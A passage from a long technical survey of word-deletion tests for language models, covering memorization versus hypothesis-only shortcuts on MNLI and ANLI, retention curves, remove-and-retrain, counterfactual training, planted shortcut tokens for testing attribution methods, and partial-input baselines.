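MNLI dates from 2018 and is easy to find online, so a language model may have been trained on its items. A model that had memorized an item might recognize it without the nouns. Alternatively, MNLI may contain shortcuts that remain after the deletion, mainly words in the hypothesis that go with one label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested both explanations.

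They began with three signs of prior exposure:

- **Guessing a hidden word.** Qwen3.8 recovered 43% to 70% of hidden words in tasks with pairs of sentences, which looks like memorization. But it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and was about the same for MNLI and ANLI.
- **Probability of rare words.** A model that has seen a text tends to give even its unlikely words a fairly high probability. By this measure, OLMo 3 32B was most familiar with the first two rounds of ANLI.
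- **Exact matches.** The training data of the OLMo models are public. Strings of 13 tokens from the premise turned up there for 72% of the items in ANLI's first round, but for only 21% of MNLI items.

Models lose more on the dataset whose text is more familiar by the last two measures, which is the opposite of what memorization predicts. ANLI takes many of its premises from Wikipedia, so familiarity with Wikipedia probably explains these signs.

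The researchers then compared items whose premises they had found in the training data with the rest. Seven of the 80 comparisons across four models showed a difference that was unlikely to be chance, and these went in both directions. This test is limited because the label depends on the hypothesis as well as the premise, and they found only 10 to 18 hypotheses per task, too few to compare. The word counts come from OLMo 2's training data, so they are a lower bound for OLMo 3 and only a rough guide to the training data of Qwen and Muse Glimmer.

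To test the shortcut explanation, they trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone. It got 54.3% right on MNLI and 42% to 43% on ANLI. They called the items it labeled correctly easy and the others hard. If cues in the hypothesis keep accuracy up, accuracy should drop less on the easy items when other words are removed.

In three models, removing nouns hurt the easy MNLI items less than the hard ones. The easy items lost 7.5 points less for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 less for OLMo 3 7B, and 2.0 less for Qwen3.8. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes negation words such as "not" and "no", the easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the hard ones.

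The other five models don't show this pattern on MNLI. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on its easy items than on its hard ones. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference between easy and hard items, whichever word class was removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't settle on a reason and acknowledge that these models may have memorized parts of MNLI.

### New items that no model had seen

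To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write most of the hypotheses. The models wrote some hypotheses using MNLI's original instructions and examples, and others using instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labeled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those with full agreement and no complaints. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without those cues, and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

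The table shows the share above the floor for the two main groups.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
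| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

With nouns removed, every model kept more of its accuracy on the items in MNLI's style than on the others, and memorization can't explain this. Within that style, the easy items also lost 11 to 28 points less than the hard ones, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models. So even the models that showed no such effect on MNLI itself can use these cues.

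All eight models answered the same 316 items, so their results are not independent confirmations. If the cue-free items depend more on their nouns for some other reason, such as their longer hypotheses, every model will show it. Most items had only one annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English. The new items in MNLI's style may also exaggerate the effect, since the hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on them, compared with 54.3% on MNLI.

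The reversal in the last two columns is weaker evidence than it looks because removing words can change the correct answer. If the premise is "The dog is sleeping" and the hypothesis is "The dog is not sleeping", keeping only nouns and verbs turns both into "dog is sleeping", so the hypothesis now follows from the premise. A model that interpreted both correctly would change its answer to entailment, and the test would count that as an error. Negation occurs in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones, so accuracy should fall more on the MNLI-style group even if the model interprets every word correctly. The comparison with nouns removed avoids this problem because it leaves the negation in place.

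### Questions the models can answer from knowledge

A model can stay accurate on stripped text without relying on shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. They altered the passages for 1,519 yes-or-no questions but left the questions intact. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better on recent test sets than always giving the more common answer, so the wording of the questions is of little help in predicting the answers.

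As the evidence got worse, most models answered "yes" more often. The researchers therefore measured *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to a random one whose answer is no. A general preference for "yes" doesn't affect AUC, and chance is 50%. The table shows the share of above-chance AUC that five models kept.

| Input | MNLI | BioASQ |
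|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis or question only | 26–51% | 64–89% |
| No nouns | 55–79% | 88–98% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 38–47% | 83–96% |

The models keep most of their performance on BioASQ without the evidence passage, most likely because they already know the biomedical facts, such as whether a drug treats a disease.

The benefit of the stripped passages should therefore be measured from the question-only result rather than from chance. OLMo 3 32B keeps 77% with the question alone and 89% with the nouns and verbs of the passage, so the stripped passage supplies 12 of the 23 points that the full passage adds, or about half. The researchers report 51% to 73% for four of the models by this measure, and −8% to 25% on MNLI. The nouns and verbs of a biomedical passage are useful evidence, while on MNLI they add little to what a model can infer from the hypothesis alone.

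### Is the result about the benchmark or the model?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that such scores tell us more about the benchmark than about the model, and the results for nouns support this. In the six models with corrected scores, switching from MNLI to ANLI lowers the share by 22 to 54 points, while the models differ by at most 23 points on MNLI. The RTE results also fit this conclusion. RTE is an older dataset that was not designed to fool models, but the simple classifier cannot predict its labels from the hypotheses alone, and the language models keep only 17% to 48% of their performance on it without nouns.

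The other deletions complicate the picture. These are the ranges for the four open models.

| Change to the text | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 47–70% | 14–29% |
| Verbs removed | 66–79% | 49–60% |
| Adjectives removed | 77–82% | 64–72% |
| Numbers removed | 96–98% | 65–71% |
| Determiners removed | 91–93% | 91–93% |
| Adverbs removed | 73–77% | 82–84% |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 30–38% | 8–23% |
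| All words shuffled | 32–52% | 2–18% |
| Premise removed | 17–39% | 15–32% |

Removing adverbs, which include "not" and "never", hurts models more on MNLI than on ANLI. Restoring the adverbs to a text of only nouns and verbs raises the share by 19 to 24 points on MNLI, but by only 1 to 5 on ANLI. ANLI depends much more on numbers, as one would expect of statements based on encyclopedia articles. The words that matter differ between the datasets, which supports a broader form of the conclusion than the contrast in nouns does.

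Cues in the hypothesis probably explain only part of the gap between MNLI and ANLI when nouns are removed. The simple classifier gets about 42% right on both the new cue-free items and ANLI, so if cues were the whole explanation, the models should keep similar shares on both without nouns. Instead, they keep an average of 48% on the cue-free items and 25% on ANLI. The average share is also 13 points higher on MNLI-style items than on cue-free ones, but 29 points higher on MNLI than on ANLI. ANLI's larger proportion of nouns, its longer premises, and the selection of items that had fooled earlier models could all contribute to the rest of the gap.

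Models don't always need the premises in ANLI either. With the premise removed, GPT-4o keeps 37% of its above-chance performance on ANLI and 26% on MNLI, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer also keep more on ANLI than on MNLI. GPT-4o does worse on ANLI when both sentences lose their nouns, keeping 26%, than when the premise is removed. It may have learned some of the facts in the hypotheses, as with BioASQ, and it can't use them when the names are missing.

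The model also matters. On the same MNLI items without nouns, OLMo 3 32B keeps 70% and Muse Glimmer 47%. The benchmark can't explain that difference, though the researchers used only one prompt wording per task, which might suit one model better than the other. For verbs, the models differ by up to 15 points on MNLI, while the gap between the benchmarks is only 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The conclusion is therefore right for nouns on these datasets, but it doesn't apply to every word class.

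### A curve made of word classes

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) came closer to a retention curve in *CAVEWOMAN* by removing word classes in stages. They tested eight models on five datasets to find out whether users could save money by writing prompts without grammar. The table shows two of their results, from GSM8K (school math problems) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

| Words kept | GPT-5.4 on GSM8K | GPT-4o on BoolQ |
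|---|---|---|
| All | 90.8% | 81.5% |
| All but articles, prepositions and similar words | 82.8% | 74.1% |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 41.5% | 35.7% |
| Nouns and numbers | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| The first 15 of those | 1.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4 solves most of the math problems without small grammatical words, but fewer than half from nouns, verbs and numbers. That is plausible, since "three more than Tom" and "three times as many as Tom" need different arithmetic. (The list of model versions gives an identifier for the original GPT-5 of August 2025, so the exact model is uncertain.)

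The BoolQ column must reflect more than lost information, because random guessing would get about half of the questions right and GPT-4o gets none. The models wrote free answers and a program extracted a "yes" or "no" from them, so an unclear answer or a request for the full question counted as wrong. The same problem affects some scores on intact inputs, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.0% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Adeyemi and colleagues also reduced the maximum answer length as they shortened the questions, from 400 tokens at the first level to 20 at the last. Twenty tokens leave little room to work out a math problem, which could explain much of the final drop.

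Nobody appears to have published a retention curve for a current language model with words ranked by how much the model relies on them. Some studies include parts of this design. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) deletes the same common word from every prompt, testing one word at a time, but gives no curve. Removing "the" hardly affects question answering, but removing "a" lowers performance, and such deletions do more damage in long texts. *Noiser* (2025) ranks words by attribution and removes the least important ones until a second model can no longer predict the original output, choosing a separate set of words for each input. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) deletes words by rules such as frequency and keeps between 90% and 10% of the text, but it has a language model rebuild the text and then counts how many facts survive.

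OLMo 3 would be a good candidate for a ranked curve. Its weights are public, so a tester could rank the words by integrated gradients and recenter the answer scores at every vocabulary size.

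## Whether text with missing words is a fair input

Deletion tests run a model on text unlike its training data. The help-desk classifier learned from whole tickets, but the tester gives it fragments like "paid cancelled". If its accuracy falls, the fragments may contain too little information, or the classifier may handle fragments badly. If its accuracy stays high, the remaining words may have been enough, or the classifier may be giving a default answer that happens to be right.

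Suppose a customer writes, "My printer has dropped off the wifi since Tuesday", and the tester keeps only "printer" and "wifi". Any technician would file "printer wifi" under hardware. The classifier files it under billing, because nearly all the two-word tickets in its training data were notes like "invoice attached". The two words still contain the information the classifier used when it had the whole sentence, but it fails because the shortened input is strange.

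Suppose the classifier puts empty tickets in a rare category, so its accuracy on them is 5%. The tester then keeps only the word "the", which nearly every ticket contains, and the classifier labels all of these tickets as billing. If 30% of tickets are about billing, accuracy rises to about 30%. Measured as the share above the floor, "the" is worth 25 points, although it provides no information about the ticket. The gain comes from the classifier having one default for empty text and another for very short text.

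*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example of such a default. Hiding unimportant parts of a scan pushes a classifier's predictions toward "healthy", even when the tumor is still visible.

With text classifiers, the tester can compare the curve with both the floor and the share of the most common label, which is 30% in this example. Apart from sampling noise, accuracy can't exceed that share unless the remaining words differ between categories, so strange input alone can't lift the curve above it. A low curve is harder to interpret because both explanations remain possible. The check also fails when an image or table stays in place, since the model can get right answers from it.

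### Retraining on what is left

One remedy for unfamiliar input is to train a new model on it. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) remove part of every training and test input and retrain on the result. In one test, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value. A standard image classifier that scored 76.68% on intact photographs scored 0.5% on the altered ones. New classifiers trained on altered photographs scored 63.53%, so most of the fall came from unfamiliar input. Retraining would probably restore less of the score for text, because neighboring pixels repeat each other much more than neighboring words do.

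Hooker and colleagues use this method, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), to grade attributions. They remove the highest-ranked pixels, train five new classifiers from scratch at each level of removal, and compare the results with random removal. Integrated gradients did no better than random. They also tried keeping the top pixels and removing the rest, which is closer to a retention curve. All the attribution methods then scored in a similar range, so this version hardly separates good rankings from bad ones.

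Madsen, Meade and colleagues adapted the procedure to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). They use mask tokens to keep the text the same length, and they correct for repeated information. If a review says "The movie is great. I really liked it", a retrained model can still rely on "liked" after "great" is masked. The original ranking may have put "liked" low because the model didn't need both words. So they mask 10% of the words, retrain, rank the remaining words again, and repeat.

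Choosing different words to remove from each text can also reveal the label. If a method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review. A retention curve avoids this leak because the same words disappear from every input.

Retraining solves the problem of strange input, but it also changes the question. The help-desk example shows how:

1. The original classifier, f, learns from full tickets and recognizes account problems mostly by the word "password".
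2. The tester keeps 20 words, including "locked" but not "password". On the stripped tickets, f scores 45%.
3. The tester strips the training tickets to the same 20 words and trains a new classifier, g.
4. Training rewards g for using anything left that predicts the category, so g learns to use "locked".
5. On the same stripped test tickets, g scores 72%.

The 72% shows that the 20 words are enough to sort most tickets. It doesn't show that f ever used "locked". If V_k is the retained vocabulary of k words, the two curves plot

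$$\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } x \cap V_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{accuracy of } g_k \text{ on } x \cap V_k$$

Each point on the retrained curve comes from a different classifier, and f affects it only through the ranking used to choose which words to drop. If the tester dropped the most frequent words instead, the curve would be the same whatever f had learned.

An artificial dataset from Hooker and colleagues shows the same thing. Each example has 16 numbers. Four contain a signal, and all 16 contain the same source of noise in different amounts. When they removed the 12 numbers without a signal first, an unchanged linear model quickly got worse, while retrained models lost no accuracy until they started removing the other four. A linear model can use the 12 numbers to cancel the noise in the other four, so removing them harms that model, but a new model can learn to cancel the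 noise using the four alone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rates useless inputs as important, but it correctly measures how much the original model depends on them. Retraining measures how much useful information remains in the data.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That inference is reasonable for removal, but the reverse doesn't hold for a retention curve, because a high score after retraining is weak evidence about f. Madsen and colleagues also state that their method evaluates a type of model and can't evaluate a particular trained copy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry an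 attribution map is.

### Training one model to handle fragments

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise a different objection to fragments in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They point out that, with a single trained model, removing the words is clearly what caused a drop in confidence. They question where the model's reaction to the fragment came from.

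One example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to rate single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a mask token. The model never saw a mask token while learning this task, so its output for one depends largely on its random starting values and training settings. Every importance score therefore compares the model's output for the real word with a largely arbitrary number, although people expect such scores to reflect what the model learned from its data.

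Their remedy is *counterfactual training*, which adds to every training batch a second copy of each text with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, and it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Without it, deleting words from film reviews lowered a RoBERTa model's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than attention masking did.

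Unlike ROAR, this method needs only one model for the whole curve, and it is the same model that does the task. Someone who receives a finished model can't use this method, though, and a model trained on incomplete texts may use words that an ordinary model would ignore. The deletions in training also need to be random. If the training copies always kept the same 20 words, the model would learn to rely on those words, and the test would then measure a dependence that the training had created. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach and adds a check that each masked text still resembles the model's training data.

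Testers of large language models usually have to accept somewhat unnatural input. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many deletion tests put a neutral token in the gap to keep the length stable. *ICE* (2026) compares deletion with filling the gaps with other words and concludes that the choice affects the measured quality of an attribution. Neither method neutrally measures how the model handles missing words, and the substitutes may themselves carry some information about the task.

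### Why a better word list can only raise the curve

Strange input affects every point on the curve. A bad ranking causes a separate error, and that one has a known direction. Let A(V) be the model's accuracy when the tester keeps the set V, and let V_k be the first k words of the ranking. Then

$$A(V_k) \leq \max_{|V| = k} A(V)$$

If the attributions miss important words, the curve rises too slowly and understates how much of the model's accuracy a few words can support. For example, if the curve reaches half of full accuracy only at 500 words, a better list might have reached it with 20.

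This argument holds under a few conditions:

- The model, the test inputs and the removal method stay the same. Masking words instead of deleting them changes A itself.
- The tester keeps the old list as a candidate. A new search can return a worse list, so the curve is sure not to fall only if the tester uses the better list at each size.
- The final accuracy comes from inputs that played no part in the search. Suppose the ranked list scores 62%, and a search through thousands of lists finds one that scores 70% on the tickets it searched and 66% on new ones. The last 4 points were luck, so the lower bound rises to 66%.

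The bound also applies to relative accuracy and the share above the floor, since both only rescale the accuracy. It doesn't apply to differences between models, because if one model's curve rises earlier than another's, the attributions may have worked better for that model.

Tests by Hase and colleagues suggest how far a ranking of words can fall short of the best choice. The researchers kept 5% to 50% of the words in each text and measured how much confidence BERT lost in its original prediction. They chose the words either by integrated gradients or by a search that started with random sets and accepted changes that helped, using up to about 1,000 runs of the model. A negative loss in the table means that the model was more confident in that prediction on the fragment than on the full text.

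| Dataset | Ordinary training: integrated gradients | Ordinary training: search | Counterfactual training: integrated gradients | Counterfactual training: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 43.8 | −1.7 | 32.9 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ | 20.8 | −1.2 | 9.1 | −3.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 1.2 | −20.8 | −3.0 | −20.3 |
| FEVER | 9.7 | −2.0 | 5.0 | −3.7 |
| MultiRC | 13.2 | −10.2 | 4.7 | −9.8 |

On SNLI, keeping only the words chosen by integrated gradients lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 44 points, while the search found words that could be kept alone with no loss. Picking the best of many random sets did almost as well as the search. The search chose new words for every input and had many chances to find a fragment that the model was overconfident about, so a retention curve would not necessarily be 44 points too low. Counterfactual training reduced the gap between integrated gradients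 and the search on SNLI from 45 points to 19, so a good part of the search's advantage there came from strange reactions to fragments, but integrated gradients still did worse on all five datasets.

### Planting a shortcut to test the ranking

Testing an attribution method directly requires knowing which words the model relies on. To create models for which this was known, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added two new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted one of them into each extra training text, and set the label according to which token they had inserted. The resulting models correctly classified at least 99.7% of test texts with planted tokens, while models trained on the original data correctly classified 50%, so the models trained with the tokens must have used them.

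A good attribution method should then rank the planted token first. The table shows how often two methods did so. The *gradient length* is the size of the gradient for each word's vector. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes words in order.

| Method | Model | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | LSTM | 93% | 78% | 100% |
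| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | BERT | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | BERT | 71% | 99% | 69% |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 95% | 100% | 37% |
| Gradient length | BERT | 99% | 99% | 99% |

(The row with the mask baseline attributes the model's raw score. The other rows for integrated gradients attribute its probability.)

Integrated gradients worked well for the LSTM but often failed for BERT, where gradient length, a much simpler method, almost always worked. Kazemi and Elqursh's image network also uses an LSTM to process its questions, so this failure is less of a concern for the first retention curve than for one drawn today.

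Integrated gradients also did worse in some cases when the shortcut used two tokens. In one version, a planted token determined the label only if another special token was present. In another, the order of two tokens determined the label. For the LSTM on short film reviews, the share of planted tokens found fell from 93% with a single-token shortcut to 69% in the first version and 68% in the second. Trigger phrases such as "how many" are also combinations of tokens.

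A retention curve can tolerate many of these misses. Suppose there are two equally common planted tokens, and integrated gradients ranks one of them first in 29% of 1,000 reviews. Each token then ranks first about 145 times. Both will still lead the overall ranking if the misses are scattered over hundreds of other words, but not if they are concentrated on a few common words. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines such biases in attribution methods toward particular words and positions.

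Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts a more valid test than most alternatives, but warn that a model may behave quite differently on texts without them. In their own retraining tests, integrated gradients were the best of three methods for RoBERTa on long film reviews and SNLI, and the worst on three sets of artificial reasoning questions. Both groups conclude that the best method depends on the model and the task. So before drawing a curve, it makes sense to plant a shortcut in a copy of the model under test and see which method finds it.

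Recent work on language models also gives reasons for caution about integrated gradients. *DMDIntel* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that on a hate-speech dataset, integrated gradients pick out a narrow set of toxic keywords and miss words that matter through context. Masking those keywords lowers accuracy a lot, so the model clearly depends on them, but they may not show what else it uses. *ICE* left out integrated gradients for models with 7 billion or more parameters because the method needed too much memory.

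### Can a model report which words steer it?

Asking a model whether a word affects its output would take much less compute than calculating attributions. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, tested this approach on four open models, two from the Qwen-3.5 family and two from Gemma 3. While a model reasoned through a question, they removed one earlier word at a time and checked whether its most likely next word changed. When it did, they marked the earlier word in the text and asked the model whether deleting it would change the next word.

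The Qwen models wrongly denied the effect for 31% to 80% of such words, depending on the model and dataset, and the Gemma models for 11% to 46%. The larger models in each family were generally no better. Removing a single word leaves nearly normal text, so strange input is a less likely explanation here than in a word-dropping test.

Some of these effects are small, though. In one example, removing "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which put "significant" ahead at 12.1%. The two words' probabilities were close to begin with, and the change may not affect the final answer. The denial rate also covers only words that have an effect, so a model that answered yes about every word would get a perfect score.

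In another test, Jiang and colleagues looked for words in the question that strongly affected the whole response. The models denied the influence of 9% to 68% of these words. The instructions for this test told the models that common function words are almost always filler, which probably raised the number of denials.

The model's self-reports still contain some useful information. Jiang and colleagues blocked most of the influence of one word in each question and had the model answer again. When they blocked the most influential word, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school math problems fell from 72.3% to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number. When they instead blocked the most influential of the words the model called irrelevant, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 81.2%. The model could partly tell which words the problem needed, but it was unreliable about which words affected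 its output. A retention curve depends on ranking words by their effect on the output, so self-reports are a poor basis for it.

### Accuracy can stay level while answers change

Even with familiar inputs and a perfect ranking, accuracy can hide much of what deletion does. Some right answers become wrong and some wrong answers become right, and the curve shows only the difference:

$$A(k) - A(\text{full}) = \text{share gained} - \text{share lost}$$

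Suppose the tester strips 100 help-desk tickets and compares the answers.

| Answer to the full ticket | Answer to the stripped ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 6 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 4 |

Accuracy is 80% with or without the missing words, so relative accuracy is 100%. But the classifier changed its answer on 24 of the 100 tickets, so its *agreement* with its own answers to the full tickets is 76%.

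Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found this kind of canceling in current models when they added text instead of deleting it. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, they put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, didn't change, but its chance of answering an individual question correctly changed by an average of 4.3 points, and by almost 20 points for the worst-affected tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5's chances changed less, by 2.4 and 10 points. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its figures to 1.3 and 6.4. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models was about zero. Changes tended to be somewhat larger on questions that a model had been unsure about without the added text.

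Older deletion results show the same gap between overall performance and individual outputs. When given only half of each question, the 2016 image question-answering networks kept most of their accuracy but gave the same answer as they had to the full question less than half of the time. The essay scorers' kappa also stayed high when words were deleted, although many individual scores fell.

Agreement should be plotted with accuracy because overstability is about whether the model's own answer changes. Accuracy misses every case in which trigger words lead to a mistake. Suppose a network answers "2" to a "how many" question about five dogs, and still answers "2" when only "how many" remains. Accuracy counts both answers as wrong, while agreement counts them as a match. Agreement also needs no correct labels, so a company could measure it on its customers' real messages.

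If the classifier labels empty tickets as billing and gives that label to 35% of full tickets, agreement is 35% even with every word removed. The maximum may also be below 100%, because a language model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same input. Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it, then subtracted the amount of change that sampling alone would produce. For a retention curve, the tester can run the model twice on the full text. If the two runs agree on 92% of the tickets, 90% agreement on stripped tickets is close to the maximum.

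## Whether a few sufficient words mean shallow processing

When a retention curve rises early, it is tempting to conclude that the model ignores most of its input. The argument has four steps:

1. The model keeps most of its accuracy on a few words.
2. A competent reader could not do so from the same words.
3. The model treats intact inputs as it treats stripped ones.
4. So it ignores most of what it reads.

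The curve only measures how much accuracy the model keeps as words are dropped. A high score is suspicious only if a competent reader couldn't answer from the same few words. Even then, the claim about intact inputs is needed to conclude anything about how the model handles the full text. A model that can answer from a few words may still use the others when it has them, just as someone who can guess a news story from its headline may still read the story and revise the guess.

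To make shallow processing testable, we can say a model processes an input shallowly if it keeps its answer when a change to a word outside the retained vocabulary changes the correct answer. Suppose the retained vocabulary includes only "password" from the help-desk ticket "Since I changed my password, my login is broken", which belongs under accounts. Replacing "login" with "printer" makes hardware the correct category. If the classifier still files the ticket under accounts, it processed the ticket shallowly.

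In symbols, the tester needs an original x and an edited version x′ with

$$x \cap V = x' \cap V \quad \text{and} \quad y(x) \neq y(x')$$

where V is the retained vocabulary and y is the correct answer. Both tickets reduce to "password", so a classifier that used only the listed words would have to give them the same label and get one of them wrong. The measure for a whole test set is the share of such edits that leave the model's answer unchanged, among inputs that it answered correctly at first. An ordinary test set contains few pairs like this, so a high score on stripped inputs is compatible with almost any value of that share.

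### What a competent reader could do with the same words

Language is redundant, so people can often understand a sentence without many of its words. Given "dog", "bone" and "chewed" in any order, readers can tell without grammar that the dog did the chewing. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, found that the grammatical cues to a clause's subject are redundant in most simple clauses across languages. A model whose performance drops little when such cues are removed may be using the same redundancy people use.

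Whether a competent reader could answer from a few words also depends on the rest of the input. As with the red bus, "color" can be enough when a photograph shows a single object. If the photograph shows a full fruit bowl, the reader has to guess which fruit the question is about. A network that keeps getting such questions right must have learned something the reader doesn't know, such as which objects people tend to ask about.

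A reader given only the word "total" and a table of medals would usually guess wrong, because the word could refer to the total for any country, the sum of a column or the number of rows. If the table had two columns and ended in a row labeled "total", the same word would be nearly enough to guess correctly. For a fair comparison with Neural Programmer, the reader would also need to know which columns matched the original question, since the network kept that information.

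The case against the model is clearest when the hypothesis is reduced to "not". A reader who has never seen the dataset has little reason to choose "contradiction", but a network trained on it has learned that annotators often wrote contradictions by negating something. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) recounts that "sleeping" and "cat" also turned out to be signs of contradiction in such data, which no one could learn just from knowing English.

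Several studies have compared people with models on incomplete inputs, though they removed the image and kept the whole question. In *Visual7W* (2015), people who chose among four answers without seeing the image were right 35.3% of the time, about ten points above chance, compared with 96.6% when they saw it. They did better on "why" questions (43.9%), where common sense helps more. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) used DAQUAR, an early dataset of questions about images. People who couldn't see the images answered 7.86% of the questions correctly. A model trained on the questions alone scored 17.15%, and the full model only 19.43%. As on VQA 1.0, the question-only model probably beat people because it had learned which answers were common.

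### Language models that guess the missing question

Large language models can also score high on incomplete inputs through skill. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All of them scored well above chance on three benchmarks. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a grade-school science test where guessing gives about 25%.

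To find out how, Balepur and colleagues classified 180 written reasoning traces from three of the models. In some traces, the models gave poor reasons, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, or guessed what the question was. Their guesses matched the original question in 83% of the cases where they chose the right option, but in only 9% of those where they chose a wrong one.

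This is evidence that success on a fragment need not be shallow, but it has two weaknesses. A model may have seen the benchmark in training, and if it already favors the right option, it can easily invent a question to fit. The traces may also misdescribe how the model reached its answer, although they passed several checks, including one in which GPT-5 predicted a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time.

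In one case, Balepur and colleagues confirmed the model's stated reason by changing one of the answer options. The missing question asked which item could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

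### A human retention curve

The most direct way to check what a competent reader could do is to plot a retention curve for people, which no study appears to have published. The tester would show people the same stripped questions with the same images or tables, require an answer to every question, as the network must give, and plot their accuracy next to the model's. Each person should see each question at only one vocabulary size, because someone who has seen "color hat" will remember it when only "color" remains.

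The model has seen thousands of correct answers from the same dataset, which gives it an advantage unrelated to reading. Testing two groups of people would help measure that advantage. One group would start without preparation, and the other would first study a few hundred stripped questions with their answers. Suppose the model scores 60% with five words, unprepared people score 40%, and prepared people score 55%. Most of the model's 20-point lead over unprepared people then comes from patterns in the dataset that people can learn quickly. If unprepared people also scored 60%, the claim that a competent reader couldn't answer from those five words would be false.

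People might also beat the model. The fragments would then contain information that the model doesn't use or can't find in such odd text.

Existing results on input reduction don't supply this curve. People did poorly on the reduced questions, but the algorithm chose which words to keep in each question to suit a network. Even if the two curves matched perfectly, the claim about intact inputs would remain untested, because people who can guess the answer from five words still read the rest of the question when it's there.

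### Whether models ignore what they could do without

A partial-input baseline learns from only part of each input, so its accuracy shows how much of a task a model could solve while ignoring the rest. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied this method to ten datasets by removing the premises. On six of them, the models clearly beat always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for them, where accuracy more than doubled.

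Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that such results don't show that models trained on the complete data fail to reason about the premise, as many researchers had concluded. They compare the model to a person learning a task from examples that happen to allow cheating. The person has to cheat if the relevant context is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly when given the full examples.

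They tested this with RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions. A model given only the hypotheses scored 70%, and one given both premises and hypotheses scored 91%. They then picked test items that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain a shortcut. In each item, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct.

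One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise places her in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise she rides the ox through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. One author wrote the edits, and another labeled the results without seeing the intended labels. The table shows how often the full model gave the new correct label, with 50 items for each change.

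| Original label | New label | Accuracy after the edit |
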